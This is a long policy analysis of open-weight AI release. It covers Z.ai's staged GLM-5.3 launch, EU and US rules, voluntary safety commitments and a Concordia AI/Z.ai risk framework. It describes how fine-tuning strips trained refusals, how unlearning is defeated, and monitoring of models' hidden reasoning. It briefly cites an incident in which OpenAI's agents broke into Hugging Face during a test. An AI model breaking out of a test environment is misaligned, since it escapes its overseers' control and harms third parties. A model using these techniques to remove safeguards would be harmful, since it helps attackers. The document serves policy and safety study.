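There was never a serious possibility that testing would stop the release. Z.ai announced the delay and the approximate release date together, before its partners could have finished testing, and it named no result that would have made it stop. Its model card lists scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the safety evaluation that delayed the release. Mistral released Large 4 in much the same way in October. In a staged release of this kind, the decision before each step is only a formality, because the developer has already decided to go ahead.

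Z.ai may have improved the model in the second way, since it now usually refuses direct requests. This helps a school or small business that installs GLM-5.3 unchanged, and perhaps deters a few casual troublemakers. It does not stop anyone willing to spend an hour getting around the refusals, so the critics whom Baptista and Chen quote doubt that such safeguards still work once a model has been downloaded.

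The staged release left some time to prepare, but not much. Z.ai could have tied the release to repairs instead of a date, but at the pace of open-source repairs in the first weeks of Glasswing, fixing the 1,097 serious flaws in its register would take about 20 months, and another developer would publish an equally capable model long before then. Waiting until 12 November, when the usual 90 days for repairs would have ended, would have given the maintainers of widely used software six times as long, but it would also have kept the model from defenders who cannot use a hosted service.

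Z.ai had a business reason not to delay the open release for months. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and KrASIA reports that they had risen more than 2,000 percent by late June on the success of GLM-5.2. They fell 3.6 percent on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Two weeks of hosted access cost Z.ai nothing, since customers who wanted the new model had to buy it from Z.ai, but a longer delay would have given Moonshot and DeepSeek time to catch up.

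The order of events weakened the staged release more than its two-week length did. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights appeared, Anthropic about a month after and Irregular about two months after. All three found weaknesses, which Z.ai could no longer fix in the copies already in circulation. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 in July, so a request to examine its successor in August would have been plausible, although a Chinese company might hesitate to give the American government an unreleased model. Irregular or a Chinese university could have done similar work in those two weeks and published the results with the model.

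## Government rules: one European rulebook and an American exemption

Laws that impose duties on developers after release are hard to apply to published weights, as California's legislature found in 2024 with the bill SB 1047.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill that February. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". A company can easily shut down a model it hosts but not one whose weights it has published, so many open-source developers feared that the bill would in effect forbid them to publish.

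Wiener amended the bill in June. The revised definition of a full shutdown covered training, the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them, so a company that had published its weights would have had to switch off only its own service. Even so, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might delete.

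The amendment made the shutdown duty workable but nearly useless for open models, since the copy that most needs switching off is the one an attacker has. The bill's other main duty was stronger. It required developers to take reasonable care, before release, that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Derivatives included copies fine-tuned by other people, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. OpenAI's imagined attacker, with a budget of at least a million dollars, could have stayed under that limit, so a developer covered by the bill would have had good reason to run a test like OpenAI's.

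Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. OpenAI's gpt-oss gives his objection some support. The larger version cost about $4.2 million to train, far below the bill's threshold, but OpenAI still thought it needed a worst-case test. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents but does not include a shutdown requirement.

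### What the European Union asks of open models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has regulated general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every developer of such a model must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. Developers of open models are exempt from these last two duties, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there.

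The exemption covers only paperwork. It makes sense because a developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already made public much of what the paperwork would contain. The licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Mistral's licence for Large 4 requires one from companies that sell access to the model, so it would probably not qualify.

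Even a model with a fully open licence loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. According to its preamble, transparency alone is not enough to exempt such a model. Outsiders may learn a great deal from a model's published weights, but publishing them does not remove a dangerous ability such as helping to design a virus. Developers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

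An operation count is a crude measure of danger. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting, so the total could not have exceeded about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, even with the chips running constantly. On that estimate, the model also falls below the European line. The Commission can still classify a model below the line as a systemic risk if it learns that the model's abilities warrant it.

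### What the Code of Practice can do for published weights

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter is for models with systemic risk. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code steers developers of open models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that use the model, because developers can do little to monitor an open model once it is out. The table shows how the Code's main measures work under each kind of release.

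| Measure | If the weights are public | If the developer hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Possible before release, and should include hostile fine-tuning | Possible before release, and useful again afterwards |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Stays with every copy, though users can teach the model the material again | Stays with the model |
| Trained refusals | Protect honest users, but anyone can remove them | Work until somebody gets round them, and the developer can then retrain |
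| Filtering requests and answers | Covers only the developer's own service | Covers every user |
| Opening access in stages | Possible until the weights are out | Possible throughout |
| Guarding the weights against theft | Ends on publication | Continues while the developer keeps the model |
| Monitoring and reporting incidents | Depends on what outsiders notice and pass on | Can draw on the developer's own records |

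Under the Code, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and suit the way the developer distributes the model. Read strictly, this could bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that would be dangerous without its refusals, because no known method reliably stops people from removing those refusals. A looser reading is also possible because each developer defines its own levels of acceptable risk. Two signatories could test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions about publishing the weights.

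The Code also applies the idea of marginal risk. A developer need not meet the chapter's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The reasoning is sound here, since nobody gains much by stealing a model worse than one they can download. It also means that each strong open release exempts closed developers from the commitment for their weaker models.

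Mistral signed the Code, although earlier that month its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European business leaders in asking Brussels to postpone parts of the Act for two years. The Commission offered signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, which are useful to any developer, and especially to one that sells European independence to governments and banks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed.

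Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond what the Act required, and would hold back the development and use of advanced AI in Europe. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories, so most of the companies publishing the strongest open models at the time had not signed. They are still bound by the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way.

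### Ordering a public model off the market

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The fine for refusing can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A closed developer can obey such an order quickly, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off Fable 5 within hours of the American government's letter.

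The order would work differently if the Commission found, three months after an open release, that the model helped people attack power stations. The developer could delete its own page, stop hosting the model and cancel the next version. Hugging Face could remove the copies it recognised. European companies that rent out computers would probably stop offering the model, which matters for a system as large as GLM-5.3 because few people own the 750 gigabytes of memory it needs. These steps would stop casual users and make the model harder for others to use.

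Private copies would survive the order. If 10,000 people had one and 99 percent deleted it, 100 copies would remain, and any remaining holder could pass theirs on under another name. A criminal could also run the model on computers rented in a country that ignores the order. But a hospital that had built its security tools on the model would have to replace them. Most defenders would therefore lose the model while the most determined attackers kept it, although fewer people would have the means to run it.

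A withdrawal order can still protect people indirectly. A developer that expects a large fine for a reckless release has reason to test more carefully beforehand, and stopping the next version limits how far the danger grows. But both effects depend on regulators learning about a dangerous model early. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the systemic-risk line. Its preamble calls this notice especially valuable for planned open releases, because the rules are harder to enforce after release.

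Notification does not give the Commission a veto, and the Code's timing is too generous for open models. A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a full safety report when it releases a model, but may deliver it up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim version. After reading a late report, the office could still have a hosted model shut down, but it could not have shut down copies of GLM-5.3 downloaded during three weeks on Hugging Face.

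### The American framework and its exemption

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. President Trump's main step on testing was his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Shortly before, he had abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

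The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials had wanted 14.

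The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and its testing section rules out any reading that would require a license to publish or release a model. However, the process suits developers that can give a few partners access to a model while withholding it from everyone else. A developer that publishes weights skips that stage unless it first offers a private preview, as Z.ai and Mistral did.

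Officials introduced the distinction when they turned the order into a framework, which they showed to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covered only closed models, and only those with leading abilities that could threaten national security. It did not clearly define either condition. It also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. During the 30-day review, a closed developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. These requirements could burden a company whose staff want to work with its newest model.

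Three people familiar with the policy gave a similar account of the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Reports agreed on the exemption itself but differed on whose models it covered. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described it as covering open models from American companies. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials had told American companies that Chinese open models would also be exempt from testing. The difference matters little in practice, because a voluntary American programme could not compel a Chinese company to take part. The decision was a setback for Amodei, who had just called for mandatory tests of both open and closed models.

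The exemption began to look temporary almost immediately. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported, citing sources at the meeting, that officials were considering adding open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing Wired, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

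Whether it has done so is unclear, because the framework is secret. It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported. In late November, 聯合新聞網's *開放權重AI模型 再成華府焦點*, a Taiwanese digest of a Reuters report, still described the summer exemption and mentioned no reversal. It called the exemption a victory for Nvidia, which did not want extra regulation of open models. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. That policy could include testing open models, but the statement does not indicate that it does.

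Secrecy makes the framework harder to judge. It makes sense to classify the test questions, because a developer could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn which skills matter. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts this, but told Mitchell that there was no good reason to hide how the programme worked. An open developer cannot plan a release around the rules if it does not know whether they apply to it.

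The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is now partly responsible for any new policy. It has until 1 February 2027 to make recommendations and is considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

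His principle is clear for OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, but if a stranger retrains an open model and aims it at a bank, the product could be the developer's original, the stranger's version or the program that connects it to the internet. Clayton has noticed that open models raise a separate problem. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that after the force's first meeting, he warned that people could use released models for good or "nefarious" purposes. Incident reports would come mostly from closed developers, because open developers have no records of how people use downloaded copies.

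Congress may act too. Democrats won both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Leadership Now, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. For open weights, the government would have to use that power before publication, and the administration has so far rejected any compulsory check at that point. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but officials did not agree its first deadlines with them until 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

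### Proposals on Chinese models

American proposals on Chinese open models mostly concern the businesses that use them. In July officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing alongside the possible Entity List restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By 18 November the government had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. It was considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, three people told Reuters (reported in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The aim was to discourage reliance on the models without angering industry or Beijing.

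Such use is widespread. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a report from Republicans on two House committees. In August, 60 percent of American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes companies that run the models on their own computers. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token through a hosted service, though the committees did not work out what it costs a company to host a model itself.

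Uren found the report vague about the danger. It warned that risks were rising and that ordinary security tests might miss them, but that is probably true of any AI model. DoorDash, one of three companies the committees questioned, told them that it treats all the model's output as untrusted and checks the files for tampering. Those precautions address the hijacking weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models better than a notice on a website would.

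Disclosure would also be hard to define. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it is unclear how much additional training makes a Chinese model American. The rule would do nothing about misuse, because criminals would not disclose which models they use. It would mainly help against economic dependence, which Uren considers the larger danger. He favours the committees' proposal to build up American open models instead, and the administration agrees at least in principle. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants American open models to become a leading choice abroad.

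China's rules also leave most of the decision about weights to developers. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the Chinese public, whether the underlying model is open or closed, and Özcan and colleagues observe that they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. More specific guidance came in September 2025, when the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it and that criminals can use open models to make malicious ones. It encourages developers and open-source communities to improve their safety work. As guidance, it carries no penalties, so it could support a cautious release like Z.ai's but would not have required one.

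### What each kind of rule rewards

Europe applies its strictest duties to any model with systemic risk, however the developer releases it. The American framework, as officials described it in August, applied only to closed models. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that can find and exploit flaws in banking software. One sells access and can block suspicious users, and the other wants to publish its weights. The American framework, as described, would cover only the first company's model.

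In Europe both the open and the closed developer would have to test their models and show that their safeguards suited the release. The closed developer would find this easier, so the rule favours closed release in practice even though it applies to both methods. It gives the open developer a reason to filter its training data, to try altering its own model before somebody else does, or to publish a weaker model and host the stronger one. It also gives that developer a reason to keep its training just under 10^25 operations, or to avoid Europe. Meta chose to avoid Europe with Llama 4 when it denied the licence for its image-reading models to people and companies based in the EU. The weights were public anyway, so this did more for Meta's legal position than for the safety of Europeans.

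Under the August framework, the bank-hacking model would get a month of government testing if its developer sold access but none if its developer published it, even though publication can't be reversed. Few closed developers would give away a valuable model to avoid a voluntary review, so the exemption probably won't persuade Anthropic to publish Claude. It is more likely to affect companies that already publish their models, by removing a reason to run expensive tests. The government would learn what those models can do at the same time as everybody else. The exemption doesn't solve a problem Özcan and colleagues warned about in 2025, that one company could freely publish a model that another thought too dangerous to release openly.

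In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli makes a serious case for treating open and closed models differently. He argues that when a government tests a closed model, it examines the product customers will use, whereas thousands of people may alter an open model within days and make the test result obsolete. Users might then take the original approval as a guarantee. He also argues that a federal queue would burden small American developers more than large ones, and would help China if it slowed American releases. Oktenli would test finished systems with access to passwords, browsers and live networks, because a model in a repository cannot act on its own.

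Oktenli is right that approving the original model would provide little evidence about an altered copy, but worst-case fine-tuning tests are designed for this problem. Testing finished systems protects a bank that installs an AI agent, but it misses criminals, who will not submit their systems for inspection. Mistral's early appeal to deployers missed them for the same reason. Oktenli's narrower proposals, such as encouraging open developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat, would fit an exemption or a testing rule equally well.

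His worry about delay is weaker than it looks. Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 10 August and published them 66 days later, so a 30-day government test could have fit in that time without delaying the release. Mistral hosted Large 4 for 23 days before releasing the weights, so a test there would have delayed them by about a week. The burden would be heavier for a university or small company that has no hosted service to sell in the meantime, which is a reason to exempt models by capability, regardless of how they are released.

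That is roughly what Wired's sources said the White House was planning in August. Because the test is classified, such a rule would have to specify how an open developer learns that its model has reached the threshold. The June order already lets developers ask the government to decide before release whether a model has reached it, but an exempt company has no particular reason to ask.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that policy should not favour one way of developing models over another. It makes this argument to defend open models against restrictions, but the same principle counts equally against an exemption for open models alone. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a trade. Leading developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. They would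 get it in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

This would reward closed developers for publishing and tie the reward to a test, which neither Europe's rules nor the August framework does. The proposal's weak point is the schedule. Z.ai and Mistral announced their release dates before testing was complete, and a company that must publish by June to keep its legal protection would be under similar pressure to find that its model is safe. The evaluators would need the power to let a developer miss the deadline without losing its protection.

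## Voluntary standards: the Seoul commitments, the White House accord and the Z.ai framework

AI developers have also made safety promises that no law requires. Both companies that publish their models' weights and companies that keep them private have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026. Neither text has separate rules for open models. In November 2026, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published a framework that includes such rules.

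### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories included the closed developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the open developers Meta and Mistral, and Zhipu, the company now called Z.ai. The UK government called the agreement a world first, with companies from the United States, China and the Middle East.

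In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The company would explain how it assesses severe risks, the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it would stay below that threshold. A company that could not do so would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

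They mentioned weights only in connection with theft, promising to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The word "unreleased" allows for companies that publish their weights, but the text sets no conditions for doing so.

Signatories also promised to consider how well their safeguards work against "foreseeable use and misuse". Developers can foresee that some people will strip the refusals from a downloaded model, so on a strict reading they would have to assess open models with the refusals removed. But the text does not mention fine-tuning or define deployment, so a company could test its model only as released and claim to have complied.

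Another gap is that the commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Spark Open were both somewhat less capable than their developers' best models when they came out, so they arguably fell outside the commitments. A developer that keeps its newest model closed and publishes an older one could argue that the commitments never apply to its open releases.

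### Who kept the Seoul promise

Four more organisations joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which of the twenty have published a framework, and its December 2025 list is below.

| What the organisation had published | Organisations |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
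| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten months after the Seoul deadline, all the leading closed developers had published the safety frameworks they promised. So had Meta and Nvidia, which release model weights, so openness alone does not explain why other signatories had not. Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu, which had released some of the strongest open models, had not published theirs, though some may have done so since. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for similar planning. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments.

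Missing the deadline cost these companies little. The commitments carry no penalty, and METR keeps its list on its own initiative.

A company that publishes a framework can rewrite it, provided it explains the change publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision may mean that a company is learning, or that it is moving its limits as its models approach them. Outsiders can tell which only by comparing the versions.

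### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, though both companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

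The accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
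3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

None of the four layers mentions weights. During training and testing, the controls suit open and closed developers equally well. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a company that planned to publish its model would need the same protection against such an escape as a closed developer.

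The promises differ after a model is released. Google can monitor a model that it hosts. Meta can monitor Muse Spark 1.2 on its own service, but not the copies of Muse Spark Open that people have downloaded. The accord does not make clear whether Meta would have broken its promise if one of those copies hacked a bank.

The audit would also be limited to checking whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, not whether a particular model is safe enough to publish. A developer could therefore pass without fault and still publish a dangerous model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They did promise to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

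Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg described the accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

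### The December milestones

Administration officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December 2026, CNA reported. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to other systems. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee "will aim to" meet to review compliance. The first deadline has not yet passed, so it is too early to say which signatories have met their commitments.

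The dates are in an awkward order, because auditors could start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards they would audit against. A board committee that met on the last permitted day might be reviewing compliance with standards finished the same day. None of the milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, which matters more for open models because outsiders would need the findings before the weights were released.

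### A framework for open weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* starts from a problem that the accord does not address. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a general framework for advanced AI in July 2026, but many of its procedures assumed that a developer could monitor a model, limit access to it or withdraw it after release. Concordia AI and Z.ai identified the procedures that fail once the weights are public and proposed replacements. They limited the new framework to open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models anywhere, to avoid burdening developers of other models.

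The framework for open models keeps the general framework's two kinds of limit. A red line marks an outcome that the developer must not allow, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. A developer considers four factors to decide how close an open model is to these lines.

*Deployment environment* covers where people run a model, under which laws, and with what oversight. A developer that hosts its model sets many of these conditions, but a downloaded model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private flat, probably without the developer ever knowing.

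*Threat source* means whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai divide the people involved into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on one machine
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents around it
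- well-resourced actors, with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's

They stress that these groups help one another. Once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and published the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release.

*Enabling capability* is what the model can do without additional safeguards. The most important abilities are those an attack cannot succeed without, such as spotting why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. A developer can judge a hosted model with its filters on, as customers will use it, but has to judge an open model by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

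*Societal resilience* is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It improves when, for example, synthetic DNA sellers check every order or organisations install security patches quickly. This factor can count in favour of openness, because defenders can adapt an open model and run it themselves. Concordia AI and Z.ai add the condition that defences must spread faster than attackers gain access to better models.

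The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second, so a developer might rightly withhold a model this year and publish it three years later.

### What stops working after release

For models in the middle range of risk, the general framework relies on checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where and how people use the model. These measures require control of the interface between the user and the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. The developer also loses the ability to label the model's output. A hosted service can put a hidden mark in every image it generates, but someone with the weights can turn the marking off, which makes fake images harder to trace.

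The trained refusals stay with the model, but they are fragile. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. An attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. "Unlearning" tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but it has mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Researchers have defeated leading methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

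More ambitious methods are at an early stage. Some researchers want to encrypt a model so that it runs only after an authorised system unlocks it. Others are trying to confine risky abilities to a part of the model that the developer could leave out of the published version. Nobody has yet shown that either works for a model near the frontier.

Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore move most of the safety work before release, above all to filtering the training data. They also want hosting sites such as Hugging Face to check users and monitor altered copies, although people who upload these copies often drop the original use restrictions. They cite TC260's guidance that developers and open-source communities should write shared rules, state which uses they prohibit and tell users about their security responsibilities.

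### Why open models should face stricter thresholds

Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm that an ability causes depends on how many people can misuse it and on what stands in their way, as well as on the ability itself.
2. A hosted model's filters, monitoring and bans stop some of those people.
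3. Publishing the weights removes these obstacles and lets people make the model more dangerous than it was.
4. The same ability will therefore usually cause more harm in an open model.
5. A developer that accepts the same amount of harm from both kinds of release must stop publishing at a lower level of ability.

Open release is another reason to leave a wider margin for error. Nobody knows how long an open model's refusals will last, so estimates of its risk are less certain than those for a hosted model, and the developer cannot correct a mistake after release.

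The second premise is the weakest because it depends on how well developers guard their hosted models. Concordia AI and Z.ai concede that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the refusals of closed models. A closed developer with careless monitoring does not deserve the more generous threshold. The argument also has possible exceptions. Publishing a particular model might help defenders enough to reduce harm overall, and Concordia AI and Z.ai allow for this by including resilience. They also expect that thresholds for open models could rise as their users get better at finding threats together.

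### Green, yellow and red

Having weighed the four factors, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even after other people have removed the refusals or retrained the model for harm. The developer publishes the weights, with documentation and a channel for reporting problems.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with additional safeguards. The developer releases the model in stages, hosts it while it evaluates the weights, or gives access to selected users and researchers.
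- **Red:** The model has crossed a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on hosting sites, governments and defenders to limit the damage.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply, because a staged release usually ends with the weights in public. The zones imply that the model should by then have moved to green, where its risk is acceptable even without its refusals. Waiting is not enough to move it there. The developer would have to remove a dangerous ability, discover that the danger was smaller than it thought, or find that defenders could now counter it. Concordia AI and Z.ai do not say which of these would be enough.

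### One model, judged twice

Suppose a company has a model that, with its refusals removed, completes 6 of 20 simulated break-ins to computer networks. Concordia AI and Z.ai offer no figures for such a case, so the company writes its own rule. It will release the model freely if it expects the release to cause fewer than 2 serious break-ins a year, restrict access if it expects 2 to 10, and withhold the model if it expects more than 10.

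The company expects 1,000 people a year to try to misuse the model, once each. If it hosts the model, it expects its filters and bans to stop 95 percent of them. If it publishes the weights, it can stop nobody, but only 400 of the 1,000 have the equipment and skill to run the model themselves. In both cases, it assumes that the model performs as it did in the test and that the victims' defences stop nine attacks in ten.

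| | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to misuse the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who get its full help | 50 | 400 |
| Share of simulated break-ins it completes | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those attacks that real defences miss | 10% | 10% |
| Serious break-ins expected in a year | 1.5 | 12 |
| Zone | Green | Red |

The company may sell access to the model but not publish it, although the test result and the rule are the same in both columns.

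The same figures show that a single limit on harm produces a different ability threshold for each model. The hosted model would reach 2 break-ins a year, and leave the green zone, if it completed 8 of the 20 simulated break-ins. The published model would do so if it completed 1 of the 20, so the company has to set its test-score limit at one-eighth of the hosted model's.

However, small changes in the assumptions change the result. If the filters stopped only 80 percent of misusers, the hosted model would cause 6 break-ins a year and belong in the yellow zone. If defenders used the published weights to improve their systems and halved the share of attacks that succeed, the open model would also cause 6 and move from red to yellow. If a criminal group rented out an altered copy to everyone who wanted one, the open model would cause 30.

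### Judgement without numbers

The company in the example had to invent every figure that mattered. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend judging the four factors together but do not say how much lower the threshold for an open model should be. Two honest developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a less honest one could move its model from red to yellow by assuming a large benefit to defenders. This is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Z.ai signed and under which developers should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

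In the developers' defence, nobody has reliable figures for how many people would misuse a model or how well their targets would cope. A numerical limit based on guesses could look more rigorous than it was. They could still publish their estimates, as the company in the example might, so that outsiders could dispute the weakest one.

It is also unclear whose resilience counts. Published weights reach every country at once, but Concordia AI and Z.ai write of "the receiving society" as if there were only one. A model that might do little harm in a rich country with good hospitals and fast software updates could do serious damage in a country with neither. A cautious developer would set its threshold by the most vulnerable places, but then it might never publish a strong model.

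They also give conflicting advice on testing. They call testing a model after hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before open release, but they suggest simpler evaluation for models well below the best closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss was weaker than the company's best models, and OpenAI still thought a full worst-case test worthwhile. A developer that used the simpler evaluation might miss a danger that its model shared with stronger ones.

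### Loss of control

Concordia AI and Z.ai do not analyse whether publishing weights makes loss of human control over AI more likely. They say there is no substantial evidence that it does, and they promise to add the analysis if evidence appears. They still adopt the general framework's red lines for loss of control, so a model that crossed one would be suspended whether it was open or closed. They also want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's private reasoning, in case it conceals a harmful aim.

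The most serious known incident gives them some support, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a closed developer and publication played no part. But OpenAI could withdraw its prototype afterwards because nobody else had a copy, and developers can take that into account before an accident happens. Concordia AI and Z.ai reason the same way about misuse when they argue for stricter thresholds.

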